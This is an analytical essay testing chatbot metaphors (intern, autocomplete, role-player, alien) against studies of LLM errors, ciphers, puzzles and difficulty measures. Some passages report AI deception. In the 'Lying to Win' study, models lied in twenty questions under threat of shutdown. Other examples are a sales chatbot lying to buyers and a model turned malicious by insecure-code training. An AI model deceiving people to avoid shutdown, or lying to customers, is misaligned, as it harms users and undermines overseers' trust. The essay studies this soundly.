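Shanahan and colleagues explain superposition with the game of twenty questions. One player picks an object and remembers it, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot told to think of an object without naming it has nowhere in the conversation to record a choice. They argue that the chatbot makes up each answer as it goes along, keeping the answers consistent with one another.

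Suppose the answers so far fit a key, a coin and a paper clip. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name the key. If the user then regenerates that response, which runs the model again on the same conversation, the chatbot might name the coin. A person who had chosen the key would name it every time. If the chatbot gave each object the same probability, the chance of it naming the same object in all five attempts would be (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%.

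If the object changes, the chatbot probably never settled on one, but a repeated object doesn't show that it did, because the chatbot may name that object most of the time anyway. A model that names the key 95% of the time will do so in five straight attempts 77% of the time, even if it chose nothing at the start.

This implies that, in ordinary use, a chatbot may fail to keep to a plan it has not written down. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many memory tests leave the needed information in the conversation, so the model can look back at it instead of remembering it. Shanahan and colleagues add that developers can easily solve the problem in the game by letting the chatbot record its object in a hidden note. Writing out intermediate steps could serve the same purpose, as long as the software keeps those steps for later turns.

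### Invention, outdated belief and deception

A person may say something false because they made it up, sincerely believe it or want to deceive someone. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no literal beliefs or intentions, but that it can play characters who have them. They propose telling the three kinds of falsehood apart by asking the chatbot the same question again.

If a chatbot is making up an answer, regenerating it should produce a range of different claims. Someone who asks for a source ten times might get ten different titles. The answers should mostly agree if the model has wrong information in its weights. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Whenever it is asked for the current champion, it names France, the 2018 winner, because a truthful and knowledgeable person in 2018 would have.

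A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, so the user has to ask in different conversations to detect the deception. In their example, someone has set up a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth. When two buyers ask about the same car, the chatbot has to lie about its age to the one who knows only the mileage, and about its mileage to the one who knows only the age. A person who plays each buyer in turn can compare the answers and expose the lies.

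This procedure sorts falsehoods by cause, but it doesn't show whether an answer is false. Correct answers also tend to stay the same, and a question with many right answers will produce varied answers even when none are invented. A chatbot might also invent the same plausible title every time. Shanahan and colleagues supported the procedure with reasoning and examples, not measured error rates.

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) tested models for deception with a version of twenty questions. They had a model choose from a list of three to five objects and write down its choice at every turn. Then they copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. They counted a model as deceptive if it answered "no" in every copy, since it had chosen one of those objects. GPT-4o never did this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3-235B never did it under the ordinary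 rules, but they did it in 26.72% and 42.00% of games, respectively, after a warning that losing would mean being shut down. When the rules only explained how the model could lose, the rates were 1.28% and 0.32%.

This fits the idea that a threat of shutdown brings out a character who wants to survive, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The score counted only the "yes" and "no" answers, so a model could also have scored as deceptive by switching to a different object in the copy that named its choice. The model also wrote its choice down, so the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot commits to an object without writing it down.

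### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic extend the role-play account to post-trained chatbots. Under their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user who wants to predict a chatbot's behavior should ask what the Assistant is like.

Marks and colleagues use this to defend human-like reasoning about chatbots. They accept that attributing beliefs and goals to the network may be a mistake, but readers attribute them to characters in novels, and a novelist has to keep track of them to write a convincing scene. If the network keeps track of the Assistant's traits in a similar way, then reasoning about those traits should help predict its behaviour, whether or not anyone really has them. This gives Dennett's intentional stance a clearer target, since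 the user applies it to the character and not to the network.

The persona selection model predicts some errors that the autocomplete metaphor does not explain. Because most characters in the training text are human, the Assistant may describe itself as human too. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter article on the same idea, describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Users therefore have particular reason to doubt a chatbot's reports of physical actions or experiences, since a human character would naturally make such reports.

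Human-like emotions could also affect a chatbot's work. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did. The autocomplete metaphor could explain the panicked words after the fact, but the role-player metaphor also gives a reason to expect worse decisions, because panicked people make them.

The account also predicts how a bad habit might spread during training. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code in secret, so the training may have led the model to play one. When users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious in other conversations, presumably because an obedient character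 would also write the code. Developers can use this prediction more easily than users, who rarely know what examples a chatbot was trained on.

Some errors are hard to attribute to any human character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues reply that an author can't write a character who knows more than the author does. If a character in a novel gives the wrong boiling point of water, the author may have believed it was right. Similarly, the network may try to portray an assistant who counts correctly but fail because it can't count. On this account, a chatbot has human-like intentions, but its ability to carry them out need not be human-like.

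This reply is reasonable, but it makes the metaphor harder to test, because human-like errors count in its favour while strange ones are attributed to the network's limits. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two conflicting versions of the Assistant, one of which treats simple questions as tricks. Nobody would have predicted this error from a description of a helpful, knowledgeable assistant. The metaphor can forecast errors only if its proponents specify beforehand which ones belong to the character and which to the network.

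Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They contrast it with a popular picture of the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing the Assistant as a mask. That picture combines the role-player with the alien. If the network had aims of its own, knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict the network's behavior in unfamiliar situations. They think the ordinary, aimless text that models produce outside conversations is evidence against strong versions of this view, but does not prove that the Assistant explains everything.

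### Forecasts for the six tasks

The autocomplete metaphor predicts a high risk of error when the correct answer is no more likely as text than a wrong one. Citing an obscure source is the clearest case, because an invented reference can look just like a real one. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is also risky, since most of the products will never have appeared in the training text. So is counting letters, because the model processes tokens that can cover several letters, and people rarely write down how many letters a word has. A competition problem carries a medium risk, because published solutions make many of its steps predictable, but perhaps not the crucial one. The software job also carries a medium risk, because much of the code will be routine but the limits will be particular to the job. The metaphor doesn't predict what a chatbot will do when a user objects to a right answer,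 because people in the training text sometimes give way and sometimes stand firm.

These ratings follow from the training objective. Someone who believes autocomplete can't do anything new would raise the rating for the competition problem to high. Someone who expects checkable rewards to correct likely mistakes would lower the ratings for both mathematics tasks.

The role-player metaphor's predictions depend on which character the chatbot is playing. An assistant who is supposed to be helpful and knowledgeable would have a source ready, so the risk of an invented one is high, although a scrupulously honest character would admit to not having one. A polite assistant is also likely to give way when the user objects. Unlike the other metaphors, this one predicts that telling the chatbot to play a stubborn examiner should make it stand firm more often. The risk on the software job is medium,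 because a conscientious contractor would respect unstated limits but a long job gives the character more time to drift. The metaphor makes no prediction about letter counting or either mathematics task, since a character's good intentions don't show whether the network can get the answer.

The table compares these forecasts with those for the intern and the alien. The intern forecasts are averages of the earlier ratings for inexperience and eagerness, where 4.5 or more counts as high and 2.5 or less as low. The alien forecasts use the narrower reading, in which risk rises with how much the task leaves unsaid. The broader reading, in which an alien is a mind whose abilities need not come in human combinations, gives no forecast for any of the six.

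All four metaphors predict trouble with citations, so invented sources give no reason to prefer one over another. Letter counting and multiplication are more informative, because the autocomplete metaphor implies a high risk of error on them and the intern metaphor implies a low one. A competition problem is the best test for choosing between the intern and alien metaphors.

| Task | Intern | Autocomplete | Role-player | Alien | Comparison |
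|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | Low | High | Silent | Low | Conflict: autocomplete against intern and alien |
| Citing a source for an obscure claim | High | High | High | High | Agreement |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers without tools | Low | High | Silent | Low | Conflict: autocomplete against intern and alien |
| A competition mathematics problem | High | Medium | Silent | Low | Conflict: intern against alien |
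| Keeping a right answer when the user objects | Medium | Silent | High | Medium | Rough agreement among the other three |
| A day-long software job with loosely stated limits | High | Medium | Medium | High | Rough agreement |

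## Tests on models: do they fail where people do?

The intern metaphor implies that a chatbot will fail more often on tasks people find hard. The alien metaphor, read broadly, implies that human difficulty doesn't predict its failures. Researchers can test this by measuring how hard people find a set of tasks and then running a model on them. The ranking score should be well above 0.5 if the intern metaphor holds, and about 0.5 if the broad alien metaphor does. These tests cover only the intern's inexperience, and researchers would need a different test for an eager intern's bluffing.

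### No safe level of difficulty

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared their errors with how hard the questions are for people. The models did better on questions that were easier for people. But larger models with more post-training still had no range of easy questions where they made no errors, or where people reliably spotted the errors.

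The intern metaphor therefore correctly predicts that a chatbot will make errors more often on questions people find harder, but it leads people to expect too few errors on easy ones. A manager who has seen an intern solve difficult problems stops checking the simple ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 40% of hard questions wrong and 2% of easy ones. A user who asks 20 hard questions and 1,000 easy ones would get eight wrong answers to the hard questions and 20 to the easy ones.

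The study did not find that models fail easy questions more often than hard ones, though summaries of it can give that impression. In the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, says that the models' performance does not match people's perception of difficulty. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the UOC, told Science Media Centre Spain that larger models do better on difficult tasks but become less reliable on simpler questions. He also says that these models tend to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question. A user who expects a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something, as an intern may, will miss these errors.

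The models in the study are now old. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of similar failures in systems they could not include, among them o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the failures still happened in those systems, but not how often.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how hard tasks are for people by how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. The best models of early 2025 succeeded at almost all the tasks that took people less than four minutes, and at fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. In a linear fit, the logarithm of human time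 accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success on each task.

For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would also fail about 3% of one-minute tasks, because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it.

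The R² of 0.83 is weaker support for the intern metaphor than it looks, because it describes an average over many models. Averaging smooths out each model's peculiarities, so the time a task takes people predicts the failures of any one chatbot less accurately. METR also chose tasks that a program could score. On messier tasks, which are more like ordinary work, the models did worse than human time alone would suggest.

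The time a task takes also depends on both how hard its steps are and how many there are. Suppose a system completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It will succeed on about 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks, even if every step is equally hard. An alien that made occasional mistakes would also fail more often on longer tasks. The finding therefore supports predicting a high risk of failure on the day-long software job, but it doesn't show that the chatbot fails there for the same reasons an intern would.

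### Why the range of tasks matters

METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to hours, and this wide range strengthens the correlation between how long a task takes people and how often models fail it. Almost any system that can do some of them will do better on those that take seconds than on those that take a day. Among tasks that all take about half an hour, other differences matter more, such as whether the model has seen similar problems or whether the instructions are ambiguous.

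If r is the correlation over the full range, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation over a narrower range is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread of difficulty in the narrower set divided by the spread in the full set. An R² of 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of 0.91 in size. If a researcher chose tasks with a quarter of the original spread, the correlation would fall to 0.48. With a tenth of the spread, it would fall to 0.22. In a study of 30 tasks, a correlation usually has to be at least 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the researcher would probably report no relationship at all.

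Two studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One can find that the time people need for a task predicts the model's success very well. Another can use mathematics questions that are similar to one another and find that success is unrelated to human difficulty, as an experiment with ChatGPT described later did. Human difficulty helps a user decide whether to give a chatbot a two-minute task or a two-day one, but it is less useful for choosing which answer to check among 20 similar questions.

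A high correlation can also hide exceptions. If a model failed at letter counting but otherwise followed the curve closely, that one result among 170 would barely change R², yet the intern metaphor would still mislead anyone who needed the model to count letters.

### Dutch word puzzles

In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) tested this on short puzzles with a much narrower range. Each puzzle gave people and models three clues to a single Dutch word. One puzzle's clues describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the name of the drink and the Dutch word for lawyer. The researchers removed clues they considered obscure and puzzles that one clue would give away. Three native speakers answered each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of all their answers were right.

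The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them. The ranking score, calculated from these grouped results, treats puzzles that fewer people solved as riskier.

| Model | None right (43 puzzles) | One right (47) | Two right (53) | All three right (57) | All puzzles | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 5.1% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 39.3% | 0.65 |
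| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% | 59.2% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 88.8% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people failed. This is the study's clearest evidence against picturing the model as an intern, since a manager would expect an intern to fail most of those puzzles. But the model's errors were still concentrated where people struggled. The 43 puzzles that none of the people solved made up about a fifth of the test and accounted for about half of the model's errors. Its ranking score was 0.71, about the same as GPT-4.1's, although it made far fewer errors.

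All four scores are above 0.5, which counts against the broad alien metaphor. They are also well below 1, so a user who checked only the puzzles that people find hard would miss many errors. Some of the shortfall comes from measuring difficulty with only three people. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, all three will still fail it about half the time, so some of the 43 were probably not exceptionally hard.

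People and models may struggle with the same puzzles because both know rare words less well. Van Noord and Voors found that both did better when the answer was common in a large collection of Dutch news, with a correlation of 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people. The autocomplete metaphor also predicts that rare words will be harder, so a correlation with human difficulty does not by itself show that a chatbot is more like an intern than like autocomplete.

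The errors also took different forms. The better of the two people who attempted every puzzle initially had 79 answers marked wrong, and 47 of them were blanks, left when no answer seemed good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had 28 answers marked wrong in the comparable run. Seven were blank because it ran out of space to reason, typically after repeatedly considering the same candidates. Most of its other wrong answers fitted one or two of the three clues, so they would look plausible to someone who didn't check every clue.

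### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

The intern and alien forecasts differ most on competition mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for secondary school students. Each problem has a difficulty score based on students' results. The models included GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings.

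Lugoloobi and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model just before it answers to predict whether it will succeed. This gave them a measure of difficulty for that model. At every reasoning setting, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did. The correlation between the two measures fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one. They conclude that as the model reasons more, what is hard for it differs more from what is hard for people.

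Part of that fall may come from the probe. Its predictions also correlated less with the model's actual success rate at the high setting (0.40) than at the low setting (0.58). A noisier measure will correlate less with everything, including human difficulty. The probe's advantage over human difficulty is therefore better evidence than the size of the fall. The two kinds of difficulty still overlap even at the high setting, with a correlation of 0.45.

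The overall success rate is further from what the intern metaphor implies. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the fairly small model GPT-OSS-20B got 28 right (93.3%) at its high setting when the researchers took the most common of five answers to each problem. Predicting a high risk of error on competition problems no longer works well, at least where the task is to find a final answer, since the test didn't check proofs.

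A model can also contain information about what people find hard without failing at the same things. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to 60 models to predict how difficult problems are. The best predictions of how hard students found AMC problems had a correlation of 0.88 with the real scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty scores came from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. The two kinds of difficulty were measured on different problems, which could explain some of the gap, but Lugoloobi and colleagues later found a gap in the same direction using a single set of problems.

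GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer solutions to problems that students found harder, including many that it could reliably solve. Longer solutions were less likely to be correct on average, but their length partly reflected how hard people find the problem. A long solution is therefore a less reliable sign that a chatbot's answer needs checking than a manager might take an intern's long struggle to be.

Another approach is to rate each task twice, once for how hard it is for people and once for how hard it is for a language model. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used both ratings in *Beyond Confidence*, a study of 12 models and 38 tasks. They mainly tested whether models' self-reports predict their errors, so they had each model answer a question and then rate its effort, ability and confidence. They used the difficulty ratings to check whether the self-reports added any information beyond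 those ratings.

On the standard tasks, a model's effort rating improved the prediction of its errors by 0.088 on the pseudo-R² scale after the researchers controlled for the length of the question and answer. The improvement was 0.020 when they controlled for difficulty for people instead, and 0.008 when they controlled for difficulty for a language model. Controlling for both kinds of difficulty barely changed the last figure. This suggests that the language-model difficulty rating contained most of the useful information in the human one, plus some that the human one lacked.

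On the hard tasks, neither difficulty rating was consistently better. The models' reports of effort helped slightly less in predicting errors when the researchers allowed for human difficulty, while their reports of confidence helped slightly less when the researchers allowed for difficulty to a language model. Many of the hard tasks came from tests designed for the strongest models, such as Humanity's Last Exam, so most of them would be difficult for nearly everyone, and that narrow range could hide a difference between the difficulty ratings. The comparison is also indirect, because it measures how much the models' reports added to each difficulty rating rather than how well each rating predicts errors alone.

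Both studies suggest that users would do better with a difficulty scale made for the model, but most users don't have one. They could instead ask the chatbot to rate effort or confidence. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, the effort ratings had an average ranking score of 0.68 across task types, and the confidence ratings had 0.66. These scores are better than chance, but a user who relied on the ratings would still miss many errors.

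### The sweet spot

Some sentences, which linguists call garden-path sentences, are hard because they lead readers to the wrong interpretation. After reading "The chef hired last month worked overtime", many people say that the chef hired someone, when in fact someone hired the chef. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven difficult structures, four of them garden-path. It paired every difficult sentence with an easier version, such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime", and tested both.

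People answered only 28.3% of the questions about difficult sentences correctly, and did better on the easier versions. Very weak models often didn't show this gap because they did badly on both versions, and very strong models often didn't because they did well on both. Amouyal and colleagues call the range between these extremes the sweet spot.

Readers of "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" can confuse the banker with the barber, and replacing "the barber" with "you" makes the sentence easier. Without extra reasoning, the Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights were too weak to show the human pattern on such pairs, those with 4 and 8 billion showed it, and those with 14 and 32 billion were too strong. For other sentence structures, the pattern appears at a different level of model ability. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 got every difficult sentence of the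 banker kind right, but only 32% of those like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", when asked whether the man hunted the deer. The high setting raised that to 87%.

This doesn't mean that strong models become alien, because a model that gets everything right makes no errors to compare with people's. The comparison is also uninformative when a model gets nearly everything wrong, since it then fails on easy and hard sentences alike. A task is useful only while models get some of its items wrong and others right. One that once showed a resemblance to people may therefore stop being useful when a better model arrives, and researchers then need harder items.

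The resemblance also depends on what researchers compare. When Amouyal and colleagues ranked the seven structures by difficulty, larger models generally agreed more with people, and o4-mini had the highest correlation, at 0.93. But with only seven structures, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 31 models ranking them at random would agree with people that closely. The general rise in agreement with model size is therefore stronger evidence than o4-mini's result.

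How hard people find a sentence also depends on how they do the task. The participants saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, couldn't go back, and then had five seconds to answer. The models had the whole sentence available throughout. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that this helps models more with long, nested sentences than with garden-path sentences, where the reader has to abandon a wrong interpretation, but they haven't tested that explanation. An intern with the sentence on paper would probably do much better than the participants, so these results don't show how well an intern would do at a desk.

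Disagreement between people is another possible sign that a case is difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 64 differently worded prompts to have models label the same texts. A model's labels often varied more with the wording when human coders had also disagreed about the text, but the strength and even the direction of this relationship differed between models. A manager who knows which cases divide the staff therefore has a clue to where a chatbot's answers will be unstable, but would have to check that it holds for that chatbot.

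### Errors that models share

If chatbots are alien in a similar way, they should share some mistakes, including ones that people don't make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one large set of results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they differed in both.

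The alien metaphor predicts these shared errors, but other explanations also fit. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the autocomplete metaphor predicts shared errors too. A tempting wrong option might also mislead people, in which case the models would be making a human error. Researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing models only with each other. They would also need to know which wrong answers people choose.

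Models do not share all their weaknesses. Van Noord and Voors tested 27 models and settings on the 200 Dutch puzzles. Only four puzzles were solved by none of them, and only four by all of them. Much of this variation came from differences in ability, since the weakest model got 5.1% right and the strongest 88.8%.

Shared errors matter to anyone who uses one chatbot to check another. Suppose two chatbots each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, an answer they agree on will be wrong only 2% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on will then be wrong 9% of the time. Someone who thinks of the chatbots as two interns from different universities would trust their agreement too much.

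## Tests on models: likely text, assigned roles and social pressure

Rare words are hard for both people and models, so a chatbot that fails on them could resemble either an intern or autocomplete. To tell the two apart, researchers need pairs of problems that follow the same rule but differ in how common the text is. Someone who knows the rule should do about equally well on both, while a system that favours likely words should do worse on the problem with rarer text.

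### One cipher, two kinds of answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, built such pairs. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, you count back 13 places for each letter, whatever the message says.

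The researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site and made unlikely versions by swapping some words for less expected ones and then shuffling the word order. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

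P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor measures how well the answer matches the code, and the second how likely the answer is as a piece of English. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so the second makes no difference. For a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for several answers. Suppose it is 50 times higher for "owl" than for "own" at the end of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but the second factor is 1,000 times higher for "own". The model will then prefer "own" by 20 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as though it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

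The errors did look that way. GPT-4 decoded that sentence with "own" at the end. In another, it changed a plan to collaborate with otters into one to collaborate with others. Across a set of sentences with one odd word each, it produced the expected word more often than the correct one. The autocomplete metaphor therefore predicted both the form and the frequency of these errors. They are also hard to catch because the wrong answer reads better than the right one.

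When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, it got 99.9% right. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model makes these errors because it has no access to the letters inside its tokens. People also guess words from context, so a hurried intern might make some of the same errors.

### Common and rare versions of a task

The results for different shifts are harder to explain with the intern metaphor. A manager who had watched an intern decode shifts of 1 and 3 would expect the intern to manage a shift of 2, and wouldn't think to check it. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. People write most about shifts of 1, 3 and 13, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of 3 and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded less than 3% of sentences with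 each of the other 22 shifts.

The table gives more of GPT-4's results. In the first four rows the task stays the same but the answer becomes less likely, and in the next three the task itself becomes rarer.

| Task | More common text | GPT-4 correct | Less common text | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | Likely sentence | 97% | Unlikely sentence | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | Likely sentence | 83% | Unlikely sentence | 28% |
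| Swapping each article with the word before it | Likely sentence | 83% | Random words | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | Common word | 76% | Rare word | 67% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

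The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are common online. The last row checks whether GPT-4 simply has trouble sorting backwards. If it did, its accuracy should have dropped for numbers as well as words. Instead, accuracy differed greatly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but hardly at all between the two ways of sorting numbers. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as its reverse, while the two ways of sorting numbers came up about equally often.

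GPT-4 also counted more accurately when the right answer was a number that people often write, such as 100, than when it was a less common one, such as 83. Large numbers tend to be rarer, so McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with neighbours no more than two away, and GPT-4 still did much better on the common ones. This supports the autocomplete metaphor's prediction of a high risk of error in counting letters, although the lists in the test had up to 100 items and most words have fewer than ten letters.

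McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the work to five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3, and found the same influences. They conclude that researchers shouldn't evaluate language models as if they were humans. They argue that unlikely text is harder for a model, not that a model can't handle it. Most of the tests had the models answer without working through the problem first, which was normal for GPT-4 in 2023 but isn't how people use the strongest systems now.

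### What reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1 was an early test of whether the pattern would survive training with rewards. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave the preview version some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the shift cipher was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4, but the gap was still large.

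Task rarity had a much weaker effect. Asked to form acronyms, o1 got 100% right from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. It used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second letters, so that version may have been harder despite the similar accuracy. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. On the cipher task, a rare shift lowered accuracy only when the answer was unlikely.

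This is roughly what the formula for post-training would predict. But o1-preview is now two years old, and no known study has repeated the comparison of likely and unlikely answers on the leading models of 2026.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper on writing instructions, provides the closest recent result. It included a shift cipher task that covered all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of the words. A model that could manage only the three common shifts would have scored about 12%, so o3-mini must have been able to use the rare ones too. GPT-4o, when simply asked to reason step by step, scored 79.5%. These scores suggest that the rarity of a task doesn't have a large effect on these models. They leave open the effect of unlikely answers, because each message was a single seven-letter word from the likeliest group, which is much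 easier to decode than a shuffled sentence.

None of the four metaphors predicts one failure in the same experiment. Under a different prompt, o3-mini's score at the high setting fell to 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format. A manager would give some credit to an intern who decoded the word but wrote it in the wrong format.

Random text is a harder test for a system that relies on likely words, because no continuation is likelier than another. *Base64Bench*, a forum post, tested models on base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With strings of about 130 random characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% perfectly and decoded 58% perfectly. If errors on each character were independent, the 42% figure would imply about 99.3% accuracy per character. A model that only remembered familiar strings couldn't do this. The result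 is evidence against the idea that autocomplete means only surface matching, but not against the narrower claim that models make fewer errors when the answer is likely text.

Informal tests of newer models mostly can't help. In April 2026 the programmer Sweigart (2026) gave several chatbots an ordinary English message encoded with a shift of 13, the most common cipher, and found that even the quick models could read it. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters flagged the message and paused the conversation. That error came from the software around the model, not from the model's grasp of the cipher.

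Models' ability to count still depends oddly on how the text looks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one leading model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The choice of symbol wouldn't matter to a person counting with a pencil. The section sign is rare in ordinary text, so the autocomplete metaphor fits, although the difference might also come from how the model divides the text into tokens.

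Another result from that study fits less well. A typical leading model counted almost perfectly up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. This looks more like a counting method with a limited capacity than like GPT-4's errors, which had varied with the popularity of the number. Extra reasoning often didn't raise the limit. Across 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

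### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

People rarely ask chatbots for ciphers. Altered puzzles test whether a chatbot is matching surface features, using problems that look more like ordinary reasoning.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter analogies in 2024. In the ordinary version, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". In the altered versions, the alphabet was reordered or replaced with symbols, so the solver had to look up which one came next. People did about as well on the altered versions as on the ordinary one, while the GPT models did markedly worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that a version of GPT-4 could solve altered problems when it was able to write and run code. They took this to mean that the models had originally had trouble keeping track of positions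 in the new alphabet, not seeing the analogy.

Both sides could be right, because they tested different systems. Users should expect the failure from the plain model, and expect it less from a chatbot that runs code. The dispute also shows that adding a tool can quickly weaken the support a failure gives to a metaphor. If a tool that only does the bookkeeping removes the error, the error was weak evidence that the model couldn't reason beyond familiar text.

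*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions, which kept the structure of the reasoning but changed details and solutions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often gave the remembered solution, or a justification for it that no longer applied. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found similar errors on famous puzzles made trivially easy.

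These are the autocomplete metaphor's best results on problems that ordinary users might pose. How hard people find a problem predicts the wrong order here, because the trivial version is easier for them than the famous original. But these puzzles are famous enough to have appeared many times in the model's training data, so the result gives much less reason to expect trouble with a problem that doesn't resemble anything well known.

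### Politeness, tips and threats

The intern metaphor predicts errors from how users treat the chatbot rather than from how common the text is. People work harder for a bonus and may do worse for someone who is rude to them. If a chatbot resembles an eager junior worker in this respect, courtesy, money and threats should affect its accuracy.

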